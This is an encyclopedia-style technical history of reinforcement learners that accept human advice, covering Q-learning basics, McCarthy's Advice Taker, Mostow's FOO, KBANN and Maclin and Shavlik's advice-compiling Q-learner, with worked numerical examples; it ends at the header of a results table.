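# Advice-taking reinforcement learners: turning written advice into values and rewards

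## Reinforcement learning and the first ideas of taking advice, to 1992

An advice-taking reinforcement learner is a computer program that improves by trial and error and also accepts statements from a person about what to do. The trial-and-error part is reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. This works but is slow, and advice is meant to speed it up. A person writes advice such as "if no opponent is near, hold the ball", a compiler turns it into changes inside the learner, and later experience can refine the advice or gradually undo its effect.

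Researchers have built advice-taking reinforcement learners since the early 1990s. For most of them, the researchers wrote the advice in an advice language, a formal language they had designed by hand for one game or simulator, rather than in English. Few systems took sentences from ordinary users. The difference is easy to miss because a formal rule containing IF, THEN and words like "enemy" looks a lot like a sentence.

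### How a reinforcement learner works

Nandivada (2000) explains the basics in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of course slides from Kansas State University, using a toy world of six squares in two rows of three, with a goal in the top right corner. The learner's state is the square it stands on, and an action is a step to a neighbouring square. The step onto the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other step earns 0. The learner's policy is how it chooses actions, in general a probability for each action in each state.

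The learner tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, the step onto the goal is worth 100, the best step from one square further back is worth 90, and the best step from two squares back is worth 81. These figures are Q-values, the learner's estimates of the total discounted future reward from taking a given action in a given state. A learner with correct Q-values needs no map or plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

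It starts without them, of course. The standard method for finding them is Q-learning, which corrects one estimate after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state after the step, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from this step and the stored value.

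Suppose the learner steps from the top left square to the top middle one. Its stored value for that step is still 0, but its values for the top middle square are already correct, at 100 for going right onto the goal and 81 for going left or down. The step earns no reward, so with α at 0.5, the new value is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0) = 45. Repeating the step raises the value to 67.5, then 78.75, and with more repeats it approaches 90.

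Sarsa, the other common update, uses the action the learner actually takes next instead of the best one. If the learner is about to wander left, an action with a value of 81, the same step gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 81, or about 36. Unlike Q-learning's estimates, Sarsa's therefore account for the reward the learner loses by wandering.

The learner also has to explore by trying different actions, or it would settle on the first one that earned a reward. The usual method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon). Another is to choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, so that an action that looks nearly as good as the best gets chosen nearly as often.

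The toy world's twelve state-action pairs fit in a table, but those of most interesting tasks don't. In the simulated soccer games of *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2008), a state consists of distances and angles between the players and the goal, plus the time left. These vary continuously, so the learner almost never meets the same state twice. Dividing them into bands would still leave the table too large, since twenty measurements with ten bands each already make 10²⁰ cells.

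Learners for such tasks replace the table with a function approximator, a trainable formula that computes Q-values from features of the state. The formula can be a weighted sum of the features, with one set of weights for each action, or a neural network. Training it on one state also changes its output for similar states, which makes learning possible in these tasks but means that correcting some values can spoil others. Because there is no table entry in which to write advice such as "pass the ball", the advice has to become weights, an extra term beside the formula, or a constraint on how the learner fits it.

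### Why one number teaches so little

The toy world shows why learning is slow. At the start all twelve values are 0. When the learner first reaches the goal by chance, only the value of the last step changes. The next success along the same path can carry some of that value one square further back. With one-step updates, a goal forty steps away needs at least forty successes before any of its value reaches the first square. Methods that credit several earlier steps at once, or that replay old experience, reduce this number considerably, but they still need a success to learn from.

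Successes are rare in hard tasks. A 2008 system by Torrey and colleagues, which used carefully designed features, learned a game in which three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. The only reward was +1 for a goal. Players that acted at random scored in about 1% of games, and the learner needed about 2,000 games to level off at scoring in roughly half its games. According to Nandivada, an earlier video-game learner by Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik trained for 3,000 episodes when it received no advice (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish).

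Rewards are rare, and even a goal carries little information. If a goal comes after thirty passes and dribbles, the +1 reward doesn't show which of them helped, what would have been better than the bad ones, or whether the defender's distance or the angle to the goal mattered. The learner can work this out only from statistics over many games. Torrey and colleagues point out that a human footballer knows the objective before the game starts and can reason that a move was promising even if no goal followed.

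Lin (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, counts the thin reward signal as an advantage, because writing a reward function for a task often takes a designer much less effort than programming the robot's behaviour. But Lin also reports that people doubted whether the method would ever be practical for real problems, partly because it learned slowly. The obvious remedy was for a person to tell the learner some of what it would otherwise need thousands of games to find out.

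### The Advice Taker

That remedy is older than the problem in this form. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program, the "advice taker", whose behaviour people could improve just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. (Later authors date the proposal anywhere from 1958 to 1960. McCarthy and Minsky, in an MIT progress report, place the original talk at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958.)

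McCarthy began by objecting to trial and error. A machine could in principle try arbitrary behaviours and keep the good ones, but interesting behaviours are extremely rare, and a small, sensible change in behaviour usually does not correspond to a small change in the machine's wiring or code. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to various factors in a position. McCarthy thought this method could not arrive at an abstract principle of play such as "the opposition". Language was the only way he knew to express such an abstraction, so he argued that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it". He also noted that on difficult problems clear successes and failures are too rare to learn from. Lin made much the same complaint a generation later.

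The paper works through the example of a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program stores, in logical notation, the facts that the desk and the car are at home and that home and the airport are in the same county. It also has rules, such as that one can walk between two places within something walkable. Another premise sets the goal, *want(at(I, airport))*, and a final rule turns a wanted result and a workable first action into a command to take that action. The program deduces that walking to the car and then driving would get the man to the airport, and it issues the order to walk to the car.

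McCarthy wanted most of the instruction to be in declarative sentences, which describe a situation, with only a few imperatives. Declaratives depend less on their order and on the program's current state, so an instructor can add an afterthought without knowing everything that came before. Much of the later advice for reinforcement learners combines the two, as in "If an opponent is close, pass", which joins a description of a situation with a command. McCarthy did allow for such stimulus-response rules, which a program would obey without reasoning about them.

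None of this ran on a machine at the time. McCarthy left open how the program would pick the sixteen relevant premises out of everything it knew, which looks like the harder half of the problem. Replying at the symposium, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel assigned the paper to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and protested against the assumption that a carelessly specified program would somehow manage difficult tasks. The ambition survived, along with the plan to first build a program that people can tell things and then perhaps tell it how to learn from experience. The reinforcement learners of the 1990s could already learn from experience, but people had no way to tell them anything.

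### What it takes to use a piece of advice

Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Jack Mostow gave the process its standard description in 1981. Najar and Chetouani summarise it in five steps, and the lecture notes *Automated Advice Taking* fill in some of the detail:

1. **Request.** The program asks for advice or just receives it. A more ambitious program finds a gap in its own knowledge and asks for something to fill it.
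2. **Interpret.** The advice becomes an expression in the program's internal notation.
3. **Make operational.** The program turns that expression into something it can act on.
4. **Integrate.** The new piece joins what the program already holds, with care for redundancy and contradiction.
5. **Evaluate.** The program checks whether the advice was any good.

The third step needs the most explaining, and these researchers worked it out using the card game Hearts. In Hearts, each player in turn lays down a card, and whoever played the highest card of the suit that was led takes all the cards played (a "trick"). Certain cards carry points that nobody wants, so a sensible adviser tells a beginner to avoid taking points. The beginner understands this advice but can't carry it out, because the only available move is to play a card. *Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) defines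 the missing step as transforming well-defined expressions that nobody can execute into ones that a machine can.

Their work produced a program called FOO (First Operational Operationaliser). The lecture notes *Example Learning System* show how it handles the advice to avoid taking points in a trick, written in LISP as *(avoid (take-points me) (trick))*. FOO replaces each term with its definition. "Avoid" becomes making sure that something does not happen during a stretch of play, and "trick" becomes the players laying down their cards and the winner collecting them. After many such replacements, FOO produces a rule that a player can obey: when following suit in a trick that may contain points, play a low card. Like many executable versions of good advice, this rule is only an approximation, since a low card can still win the trick if the others are lower.

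Sometimes advice is hard to follow because it depends on missing information. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives the example "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". Players cannot see each other's hands, so a usable version has to estimate this from the cards already played. Mostow's second program, BAR, could turn the same advice into quite different procedures by applying different sequences of transformations. It cut the number of alternatives by a factor of about a thousand compared with an earlier program, but a person still had to choose among the remaining plans.

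A person also carried out step two. The 1979 paper describes a system that would translate natural-language advice itself, but with FOO, a human wrote the LISP expression and the program started from there. No program had to understand the English sentence "avoid taking points". Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, describes this type of advice taker as a compiler for a very high-level programming language, which seems about right. Most later advice-taking reinforcement learners also relied on a person to translate the advice.

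Reinforcement learners improved on earlier advice-taking systems at the last step, refining the advice through experience. *Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement* (Hayes-Roth, 1980), a Rand Corporation report, already had a human supply enough concepts, constraints and heuristics for a minimal level of play, which experience would then refine. A system built on logical rules has to do this by diagnosing which rule was at fault and repairing it. A reinforcement learner does much of this through its ordinary updates. It keeps collecting rewards after it receives the advice, and if the advised action earns low rewards, the updates lower that action's Q-value.

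### The first human teachers, and what their help lacked

The first people to help reinforcement learners gave demonstrations rather than written rules. In Lin's method, a teacher carries out the task, and the program records each step as a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner goes through this recording, called a "taught lesson", repeatedly, making its usual updates, just as it does with recordings of its own attempts. In the toy world, a beginner may need a very long time to reach its first success, but a taught lesson contains one from the start. Lin found in simulation that even a small amount of teaching saved many trials and helped learners avoid getting stuck in a mediocre way of doing the task. Some later authors call such lessons advice. Najar and Chetouani prefer to distinguish the two, because a demonstrator has to perform the task and an adviser does not.

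In 1992, Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff used a teacher who came closer to an adviser. The teacher watches the learner and, when help seems useful, names the action to take. Najar and Chetouani class this as a contextual instruction. The rest of its meaning comes from the situation in which it is given. Such advice is very easy to give, because the teacher needs no formal language and does not have to work out why "left" is right at that moment. Many people can steer well without being able to explain how.

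The drawback is that the instruction covers only one situation. Suppose a teacher calls "pass" when an opponent is four metres away and a teammate is free on the left. If the learner uses a table, this changes one entry. With a function approximator, it also affects states with similar features, but the learner cannot tell whether the teacher had in mind the opponent, the free teammate, or the time running out. To separate these, the teacher has to keep calling out in different situations, and so must be present for much of the training.

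A rule specifies in advance which features matter. In one example from Torrey and colleagues, a player with an opponent close by and a teammate open should pass. This rule covers every state that meets the two conditions, including the many that the learner has never visited, and a person can write it once, before the first game. But someone has to decide how many metres count as "close" and express that in features the learner senses, which is a milder form of the Hearts problem. Whether a rule is worth this effort depends on the task, but in soccer or a video game, where the useful conditions are few and easy to name, a teacher giving one-off instructions seems unlikely to do as well.

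### Where advice can enter a learner

Once a person has stated a rule, the compiler has to put it somewhere. There are four obvious places.

- **The Q-values.** The compiler raises the value of the advised action wherever the condition holds, by setting network weights or by adding a bonus to the formula's output. Later updates can correct it.
- **The reward.** The learner receives something extra for following the advice, or for reaching states that the adviser considers promising, and computes its Q-values from the altered total. This is reward shaping, and a careless bonus can change which behaviour is best.
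- **The policy.** The advice changes the probabilities of the actions directly and leaves the values alone.
- **Exploration.** The advice only steers the trial steps, in place of pure chance. It affects what the learner gets to see, and its influence fades as the learner explores less.

The history that follows is mostly about the first two, since that is where the builders of advice languages put nearly all their effort.

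A second question applies to all four places: what is the advice for? Lin remarks that giving an agent a reward mechanism amounts to giving it a goal. If the reward is fixed, then "hold the ball when no opponent is near" is a claim about how to earn more of it. The claim may be false, and a learner that discovers this should drop the advice. But people also say "don't foul anyone", and they may mean it whether or not fouling increases the reward. That sentence is about what they want, so it belongs in the goal. The program that McCarthy imagined could hold both kinds of sentence, with *want(at(I, airport))* written in the same notation as the facts about walking and driving. A reinforcement learner keeps its goal in the reward function, separate from the advice. If both sentences go in as advice about Q-values, the learner treats both as guesses about where the reward lies, and it will learn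 to ignore "don't foul anyone" after enough fouls that increase its reward.

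## Turning written rules into neural-network weights, 1990 to 1994

The first advice-taking reinforcement learners put advice into the weights of a neural network. The method came from KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a University of Wisconsin program that sorts examples into classes and does not use rewards. A user gives KBANN IF-THEN rules that are roughly right, and it builds a network that gives about the same answers as the rules. It then trains the network on labelled examples, which corrects some of the rules' mistakes. The method appeared in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, 1990), and *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) set out the full algorithm.

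### From rules to units

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units that feed it by the weights of their links, adds up the results, subtracts its own bias, and puts the difference through the logistic function:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum − bias))

The output is near 1 when the sum is well above the bias and near 0 when the sum is well below it, so the bias works as a soft threshold. Researchers had known since the 1940s that units with hard thresholds can compute "and", "or" and "not". Towell and Shavlik claim credit only for the idea of building a network this way and then training it.

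KBANN first rewrites the rules. Suppose conclusion Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, and also from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven conditions fed directly into the unit for Y, a bias low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate the unit would also let mixtures such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it. KBANN therefore adds an intermediate conclusion for each rule and makes Y follow from either.

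Every conclusion then gets a unit, every basic fact gets an input unit, and every condition becomes a link to the conclusion it supports. All the weights and biases come from one number, ω (omega), which Towell and Shavlik usually set to 4 because that worked well in their tests.

- For "and", each condition's link has weight ω, and the bias is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions without a "not".
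- For "not", the link has weight −ω, and the condition doesn't count towards P.
- For "or", each alternative's link has weight ω, and the bias is ω/2.
- For "at least N of these conditions", each link has weight ω, and the bias is (N − ½)ω.

So far the network contains only the rules, which are probably incomplete. KBANN adds input units for features that the rules omit but an expert considers relevant, and extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It then adds zero-weight links wherever needed to connect every unit to all the units one level below it. Finally, it shifts all the weights by tiny random amounts, because units that start out identical would otherwise receive identical corrections.

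### One rule in numbers

For the rule "A and B and not C imply D", with ω at 4, the links from A and B have weight 4, the link from C has weight −4, and the bias is (2 − ½) × 4 = 6. When A and B are true and C is false, the sum is 8, which is 2 above the bias, and the output is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If either B becomes false or C becomes true, the sum drops to 4, which is 2 below the bias, and the output drops to about 0.12.

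These values only approximate true and false, and the approximation gets worse as rules build on one another. A second rule that needs two such conclusions receives two inputs of 0.88 instead of 1, so its unit outputs only 0.74.

Now suppose the rule is too strict, because B isn't really needed. A training example comes in with A true, B and C false, and the label "D is true". The unit's output is 0.12 where it should be 1. Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For the error measure that Towell and Shavlik chose, called cross-entropy, the change to a weight is essentially

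learning rate × (label − output) × value of the condition

and the bias moves the opposite way. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. The weight on A rises to 4.44 and the bias falls to 5.56. The weights on B and C stay put, because both conditions had the value 0. The same example now gives an output of 0.25, and after two more such steps it gives 0.56. The unit has come to apply something like "A and not C imply D", although nobody rewrote the rule. An unmentioned input that was on in these examples would have gained weight too, which is how the network can pick up a condition that the expert forgot.

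The older squared-error measure would have multiplied the first step by output × (1 − output), making it about a tenth as large. This matters especially for networks compiled from rules, because they start with confident answers, some of them wrong, and squared error makes only small corrections to confident mistakes. Ordinary networks start with small random weights, so their first answers are uncertain.

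Users can also exempt a rule from training by declaring it "definitional", which makes KBANN freeze the weights and bias of the rule's unit. This suits definitions but would be a weak way to enforce an order such as "don't foul anyone", because training can still shrink the weights that later units give to the frozen unit's output, unless the user freezes the whole chain of units up to and including the network's output.

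### Recognising genes

The main tests used DNA, treated as a string of the letters A, G, C and T. The first task was to recognise promoters, short stretches just before a gene. Michiel Noordewier, a colleague, derived 14 rules from a biologist's published analysis. Under these rules, a promoter must have certain strings about 35 and about 10 letters before the gene's starting point (TATAAT is one option for the nearer string) and a "conformation", a scattered pattern of further letters. As with Mostow's card-game programs, a person translated the English into logic, and KBANN received only the logic.

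The data set had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. None of the promoters satisfied the rules exactly, so the rules alone identified none of them. The researchers trained each learner on 105 sequences, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 106. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) reports that KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network with one layer of hidden units made 8, a hand-made method from the biological literature made 12, a nearest-neighbour method made 13, and the decision-tree learner ID3 made 19.

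KBANN's margin of four sequences is small. Towell and Shavlik later repeated the comparison with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, and found KBANN's advantage statistically significant. But the repeats reuse the same 106 sequences, so they mostly reduce the effect of chance in training and can't show how the margin would change on other promoters.

With 26 sequences held back for testing, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the ordinary network's on small training sets, but only about four points below it by 80 examples. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN also stayed at least five points ahead of EITHER and Labyrinth-k, two programs that start from the same kind of rules and edit them directly.

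The network may not have had much to learn here. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega dropped the conformation requirement and accepted each remaining string if all but two of its conditions held. With no training, this classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4%. Ortega chose the number two using the correct labels for all 106 sequences, but a program that chose it from 85 training examples averaged 92.5% on unseen ones. The resulting 7.5% error rate happens to match the one Towell and Shavlik give for KBANN with 80 examples.

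So the benchmark was probably easier than it looked. In a KBANN network, going from "all of these conditions" to "all but two" only requires lowering one bias by 2ω, which backpropagation can do in small steps. A program that edits rules by adding and deleting conditions has no such simple move. (Ortega did have some help, since the decision to drop the conformation rules drew on earlier experiments and an expert's opinion.)

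The results on the second task were less favorable. As a cell makes a protein, it removes surplus stretches of genetic material, and the learner has to tell whether the middle of a 60-letter sequence is the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. The rules alone classified 61% of examples correctly, largely by labeling them "neither". The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991) lists the error rates after training, which come from ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples, with each tenth of the data serving once as the test set.

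| Learner | Neither | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary network | 5.3% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| PEBLS (compares with stored examples) | 6.9% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Perceptron (no hidden units) | 4.0% | 16.3% | 17.4% |
| ID3 (decision tree) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Cobweb (clustering) | 11.8% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.1% | 11.7% | 9.1% |

About half of the examples are "neither" and a quarter belong to each of the other two classes. Weighted by these proportions, the overall error rates are nearly equal, at about 6.3% for KBANN and 6.8% for the ordinary network. In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik drew training sets of different sizes from 3,190 examples. KBANN made less than half as many errors as the ordinary network when there were 100 or fewer training examples,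 but with large training sets its error rate was higher, at 6.4% compared with the ordinary network's 5.5%.

Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations. The rules for this task are sparse, with few intermediate conclusions to build on, and the compiled rules may hold the network near a solution that plentiful data would have led it away from. The second possibility would be a concern for anyone advising a learner that will keep practising for a long time. Shavlik prefers to say that rules are "worth" a certain number of examples. That makes rules attractive when examples are hard to get, as they very much are for a reinforcement learner that has yet to reach its first goal.

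Towell and Shavlik also tested how much error in the rules KBANN could tolerate. They damaged the promoter rules at random and compared the trained results with an ordinary network. KBANN still did better after they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, but did worse once they removed more than about a quarter of the conditions. Reversing conditions, so that "A" became "not A", did the most harm. Extra conditions probably do less harm than missing ones because training can shrink the weight of a useless link fairly easily, whereas a missing condition could be any of the inputs with near-zero links. This suggests that an adviser should mention a condition that might matter but leave out one that is likely to be backwards, though the evidence comes from one small dataset.

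### A controller for a water tank

*Refining PID Controllers using Neural Networks* (Scott, Shavlik and Ray, 1992) moved from classifying to acting. The task was to control a simulated stirred water tank, which Shavlik describes as "a simple chemical plant". The tank had a hot inflow, a cold inflow and a third stream that varied unpredictably. The controller had to keep the outflow and the temperature at target values by adjusting the hot and cold streams.

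This time the expert knowledge was an equation. A PID controller, a standard industrial device, looks at the error (the gap between target and actual value), its accumulated total and its rate of change. In step-by-step form, the new setting of each stream is

u(now) = u(before) + w₀e(now) + w₁e(one step ago) + w₂e(two steps ago)

where e is the error and engineers obtain the three constants from a tuning recipe. An equation like this is practically a network already, with the constants as link weights. Scott and colleagues compiled it, added small random links in the manner of KBANN, and trained the result by backpropagation.

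They compared four controllers: an ordinary network, the compiled network, a network with the same wiring but random weights, and the original PID controller, which did not learn. In the hardest test, they trained the networks on targets from a narrow middle range and tested them on a much wider one. The ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.0112, far worse than the PID controller's 0.0045. The compiled network reached 0.0036 and the random-weight network 0.0039. However, the random-weight network took about 25,000 training instances to get near its final error, while the compiled network took 9,400. When training and test conditions were alike, the random-weight network took 5,000 instances and the compiled network took 640.

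Here most of the accuracy came from the wiring, while the weights mainly sped up learning. In the promoter experiments, by contrast, a network with KBANN's wiring and random weights did no better than an ordinary one. Perhaps a controller's wiring, which computes an error and stores the last two errors, already contains most of what the task requires, whereas the promoter rules mostly specify which letters to look for.

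Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the tank was an easy case, and some of the trained networks changed their settings back and forth rapidly, a fault called ringing. The training also relied on the known equations used to simulate the tank. With these, the researchers could calculate how a small change in each inflow would affect the error, and so tell the network at every step which way to correct its output. Reinforcement learners usually get no such correction, for example after losing the ball in a soccer game.

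### What the rules could not express

Several restrictions of KBANN matter more for advice than for DNA. Its rules must be propositional, so they can't contain variables. "If any teammate is open, pass to that teammate" needs a variable for the teammate, so the adviser has to write a separate rule for each player instead. The rules also can't refer back to themselves, and the network has no memory of earlier steps, so KBANN can't express "keep dribbling until the defender moves." Maclin and Shavlik later extended the method to cover plans and loops.

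Conditions must be built from the network's input features. For a numerical feature such as distance, the user defines "close" beforehand by dividing the range into bands, each with its own input unit. KBANN also gives every condition the same weight, ω, so an adviser can't mark some rules as more certain than others.

Training can also change what a unit means. A unit labeled "teammate open" keeps its label as its weights change, but after a few thousand corrections it may respond to something else. The adviser then can't easily tell whether the learner still follows the advice, and any later rule that mentions "teammate open" would use the changed unit. One remedy is to penalize moving weights away from their starting values. Towell and Shavlik describe such a penalty but did not use it in their reported experiments.

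The other remedy is to read the rules back out of the trained network. Shavlik illustrates this with a unit that has a bias of 11, three inputs with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. One strong input plus all four weak ones adds up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two strong inputs alone add up to 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect the outcome, and the unit can be rewritten as the rule "at least two of the three strong inputs". *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and that people could understand them. The method needs weights that fall into a few clear groups. Networks compiled from rules start out that way, but Shavlik notes that the method does not work well on ordinary networks.

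## A Q-learner that accepts advice while it learns, 1994 to 2003

KBANN needs its rules before training begins and corrects them with labelled examples. A reinforcement learner gets no labels, and the person watching it often can't tell which rule it needs until it has played badly for a while. Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik adapted the method to these conditions. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) described a Q-learner whose neural network accepts advice at any point in its training. Maclin called the system RATLE, for Reinforcement and Advice-Taking Learning Environment, in his 1995 doctoral thesis. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) added more experiments.

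### Watching and advising

In this design, an observer watches the learner act and occasionally writes advice about what it should do, in the form of a short program. A compiler turns the program into new hidden units in the network that computes the Q-values. The learner then continues its ordinary Q-learning updates, which adjust the new weights along with the old ones. The observer can write more advice after watching further, but the learner doesn't ask for advice or stop to wait for it.

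The National Science Foundation, which supported the research from 1996 with a grant of $276,300, summarised its aims. The adviser would not have to understand the learner's internal representations or algorithms, and the advice would not have to be completely correct or fully explicit. The first aim depends on the compiler, and the second on what the learner does with the advice afterwards.

The test was a small video game. *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review written for a course at Kansas State University, describes a seven-by-seven grid on which the agent collects reward items, avoids obstacles, flees from enemies and tries to kill them. Each game starts from a random layout and ends when an enemy captures the agent or after 500 steps. The agent can move or push in any of the four compass directions, or do nothing, so the network has nine outputs, one Q-value for each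 action.

The agent views the grid as sectors centred on itself, and for each sector the network receives the percentage of the area that each type of object occupies. An advice rule about an enemy to the west therefore applies wherever the agent is on the grid.

### The advice language

Nandivada reproduces two pieces of advice from the 1994 paper. Under the first, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north. The condition is written *An Enemy IS (Near ∧ West) ∧ An Obstacle IS (Near ∧ North)*, and the action is *MULTIACTION MoveEast MoveNorth END*. If the obstacle is in the next square, these moves take the agent around it and leave the obstacle directly to the agent's west, as a shield against the enemy.

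The second piece of advice is a loop for escaping when surrounded. WHEN the agent is surrounded, has room to push something east, and has an enemy near, it should REPEAT pushing east and then moving east UNTIL it can no longer push east or is no longer surrounded.

KBANN could not express plans or loops. Maclin and Shavlik had begun to remove this restriction before they turned to reinforcement learning. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Recent Publications* lists their 1991 paper on refining rules written as finite-state automata, which describe a process, such as a plan with two moves, as a set of states and the steps between them.

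These programs leave the machine little to work out compared with Mostow's card-game advice. "Avoid taking points" names a result without saying how to get it, whereas both examples here name the actions, so the adviser has already done most of the work of making the advice operational. Somebody must still define words like *Near*, *Surrounded* and *OKtoPushEast* in terms of the sectors before the network can use them, and the compiler needs these definitions for every new task.

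Neural networks handle vague words fairly well, though. A condition compiled with KBANN's method is a soft threshold, so an enemy that fills only part of the relevant sector can partly satisfy "near". Later training can shift the point at which "near" begins to apply, so the adviser needs only a rough idea of the right distance.

The language also keeps one of KBANN's awkward restrictions. In the published examples the directions are constants, so the first piece of advice covers only an enemy to the west and an obstacle to the north, and an enemy to the east requires another rule. An enemy can be on any of four sides and the obstacle on either of the two sides at right angles to that, so it takes eight rules to express what a person would call one piece of advice, and four to express the loop.

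### Units for a two-step plan

The diagram of the first example in Nandivada's slides shows two new units that recommend actions, A and B, and a third, State 1, that keeps track of the plan.

1. **Recognising the situation.** Unit A takes links from "enemy near and west" and "obstacle near and north". Its weights and bias come from KBANN's recipe for "and", so with the usual settings its output is about 0.88 when both conditions hold, 0.12 when one of them does, and almost 0 when neither does.
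2. **Recommending the first move.** A link with a high weight runs from A to the existing output for MoveEast.
3. **Remembering.** A second link from A activates State 1. At the next step the network receives the old value of State 1 as an extra input, which the diagram labels State 1₋₁. The −1 means "one step ago".
4. **Recommending the second move.** Unit B takes links from State 1₋₁ and from another input, MoveEast₋₁, which is on if the agent's last action was a move east. A link with a high weight runs from B to MoveNorth.

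The memory is necessary because the original condition may no longer hold after the first move. The obstacle that was to the north is now to the north-west, and the enemy may have moved too. The current view alone does not show that the agent is halfway through a plan.

Unit B checks the previous action as well as the previous situation because the learner may not have taken the advised action. It sometimes takes a random action to explore, and it may have a better option than the advised one. If it pushed north instead of moving east, State 1₋₁ is on but MoveEast₋₁ is off, so B stays mostly off. The learner then drops the plan instead of carrying out the second half from the wrong square.

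As in KBANN, training can also add a condition that the adviser forgot. For example, the learner might find that hiding behind the obstacle is pointless when a second enemy is waiting there.

### From a hidden unit to a higher Q-value

The network's outputs are estimates of future reward, so a rule can promote an action only by raising its estimated value. Suppose that, before the advice, the network gives MoveEast a value of 0.4 in a certain state and MoveSouth, the best alternative, a value of 0.9. Suppose also that each output is a weighted sum and the compiler gives the link from A to MoveEast a weight of 1. When both conditions hold, A adds 0.88, which raises MoveEast to 1.28 and makes it the learner's first choice. When only one condition holds, A adds 0.12, and MoveSouth stays ahead.

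If that weight were 0.5, the advice would raise the Q-value of MoveEast only to 0.84, and the learner would keep moving south. If it were 10, the learner would follow the advice, but its estimate would be far too high and later updates would have to correct a large error. A suitable weight depends on the size of the game's rewards and on how much the learner has already learned, since its Q-values usually grow as it improves. The adviser shouldn't need to know any of this, so the compiler has to pick a weight that works reasonably well in general.

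If the advice is good, and moving east really is worth about 1.2 in such states, the learner starts with a nearly correct estimate that it might otherwise have needed many games to form. If the advice is bad, the same update that trains the rest of the network corrects it. The change to the link's weight is

learning rate × (target − Q-value) × output of A

where the target is the usual one for Q-learning. Say that moving east is really worth only 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update changes the weight by 0.1 × (0.4 − 1.28) × 0.88, or about −0.08. After eight such updates, counting only the changes to this one link, A contributes 0.46 instead of 0.88. The value of MoveEast is then 0.86, just below that of MoveSouth.

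At this point the learner stops following the advice and tries MoveEast in these states only when it explores. The correction therefore nearly stops, and roughly half of the original bonus stays in the network for a long time. This does little harm while MoveSouth remains the better choice, but if MoveSouth later loses value, the remaining bonus may briefly lead the learner to follow the bad advice again.

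A plan with several steps takes longer to correct, because Q-learning computes each step's estimate from the next step's. If B makes MoveNorth look 0.88 better than it is, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the target for MoveEast, the step before it, is too high by up to 0.79. The estimate for MoveEast stays somewhat too high until the estimate for MoveNorth has been corrected.

Loops are worse in principle, because the actions in a loop can inflate each other's values. The compiler needs one unit to detect the WHEN condition and recommend the first push, a second to recommend moving east after a push, and a third to recommend pushing again after a move if the agent is still surrounded and can still push. Nandivada's diagram has these three units, plus two memory units that record which half of the loop the agent has just done. If pushing and moving both look too valuable, each supplies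 an inflated target for the other. In a simple table of Q-values with a discount factor of 0.9, two equal overestimates that feed each other this way shrink at a tenth of the speed of a single one. The experiments would hardly have exposed the problem, because a grid seven squares wide cuts any such loop short after a few pushes.

Advice can also give a new definition of a term that the network already has. In the diagram of this case, the compiler keeps the old definition, adds a unit for the new one, and connects both to the term. An adviser can therefore extend an earlier definition without repeating it, and training can later favour whichever definition works better.

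### What the advice was worth

The first experiment used four pieces of advice under the names SimpleMoves, NonLocalMoves, ElimEnemies and Surrounded. The agents trained for 1,000 games, received one piece of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. Agents without advice trained for all 3,000. Nandivada's slides reproduce these averages per game:

| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies killed | Reward items | Steps survived |
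|---|---|---|---|---|
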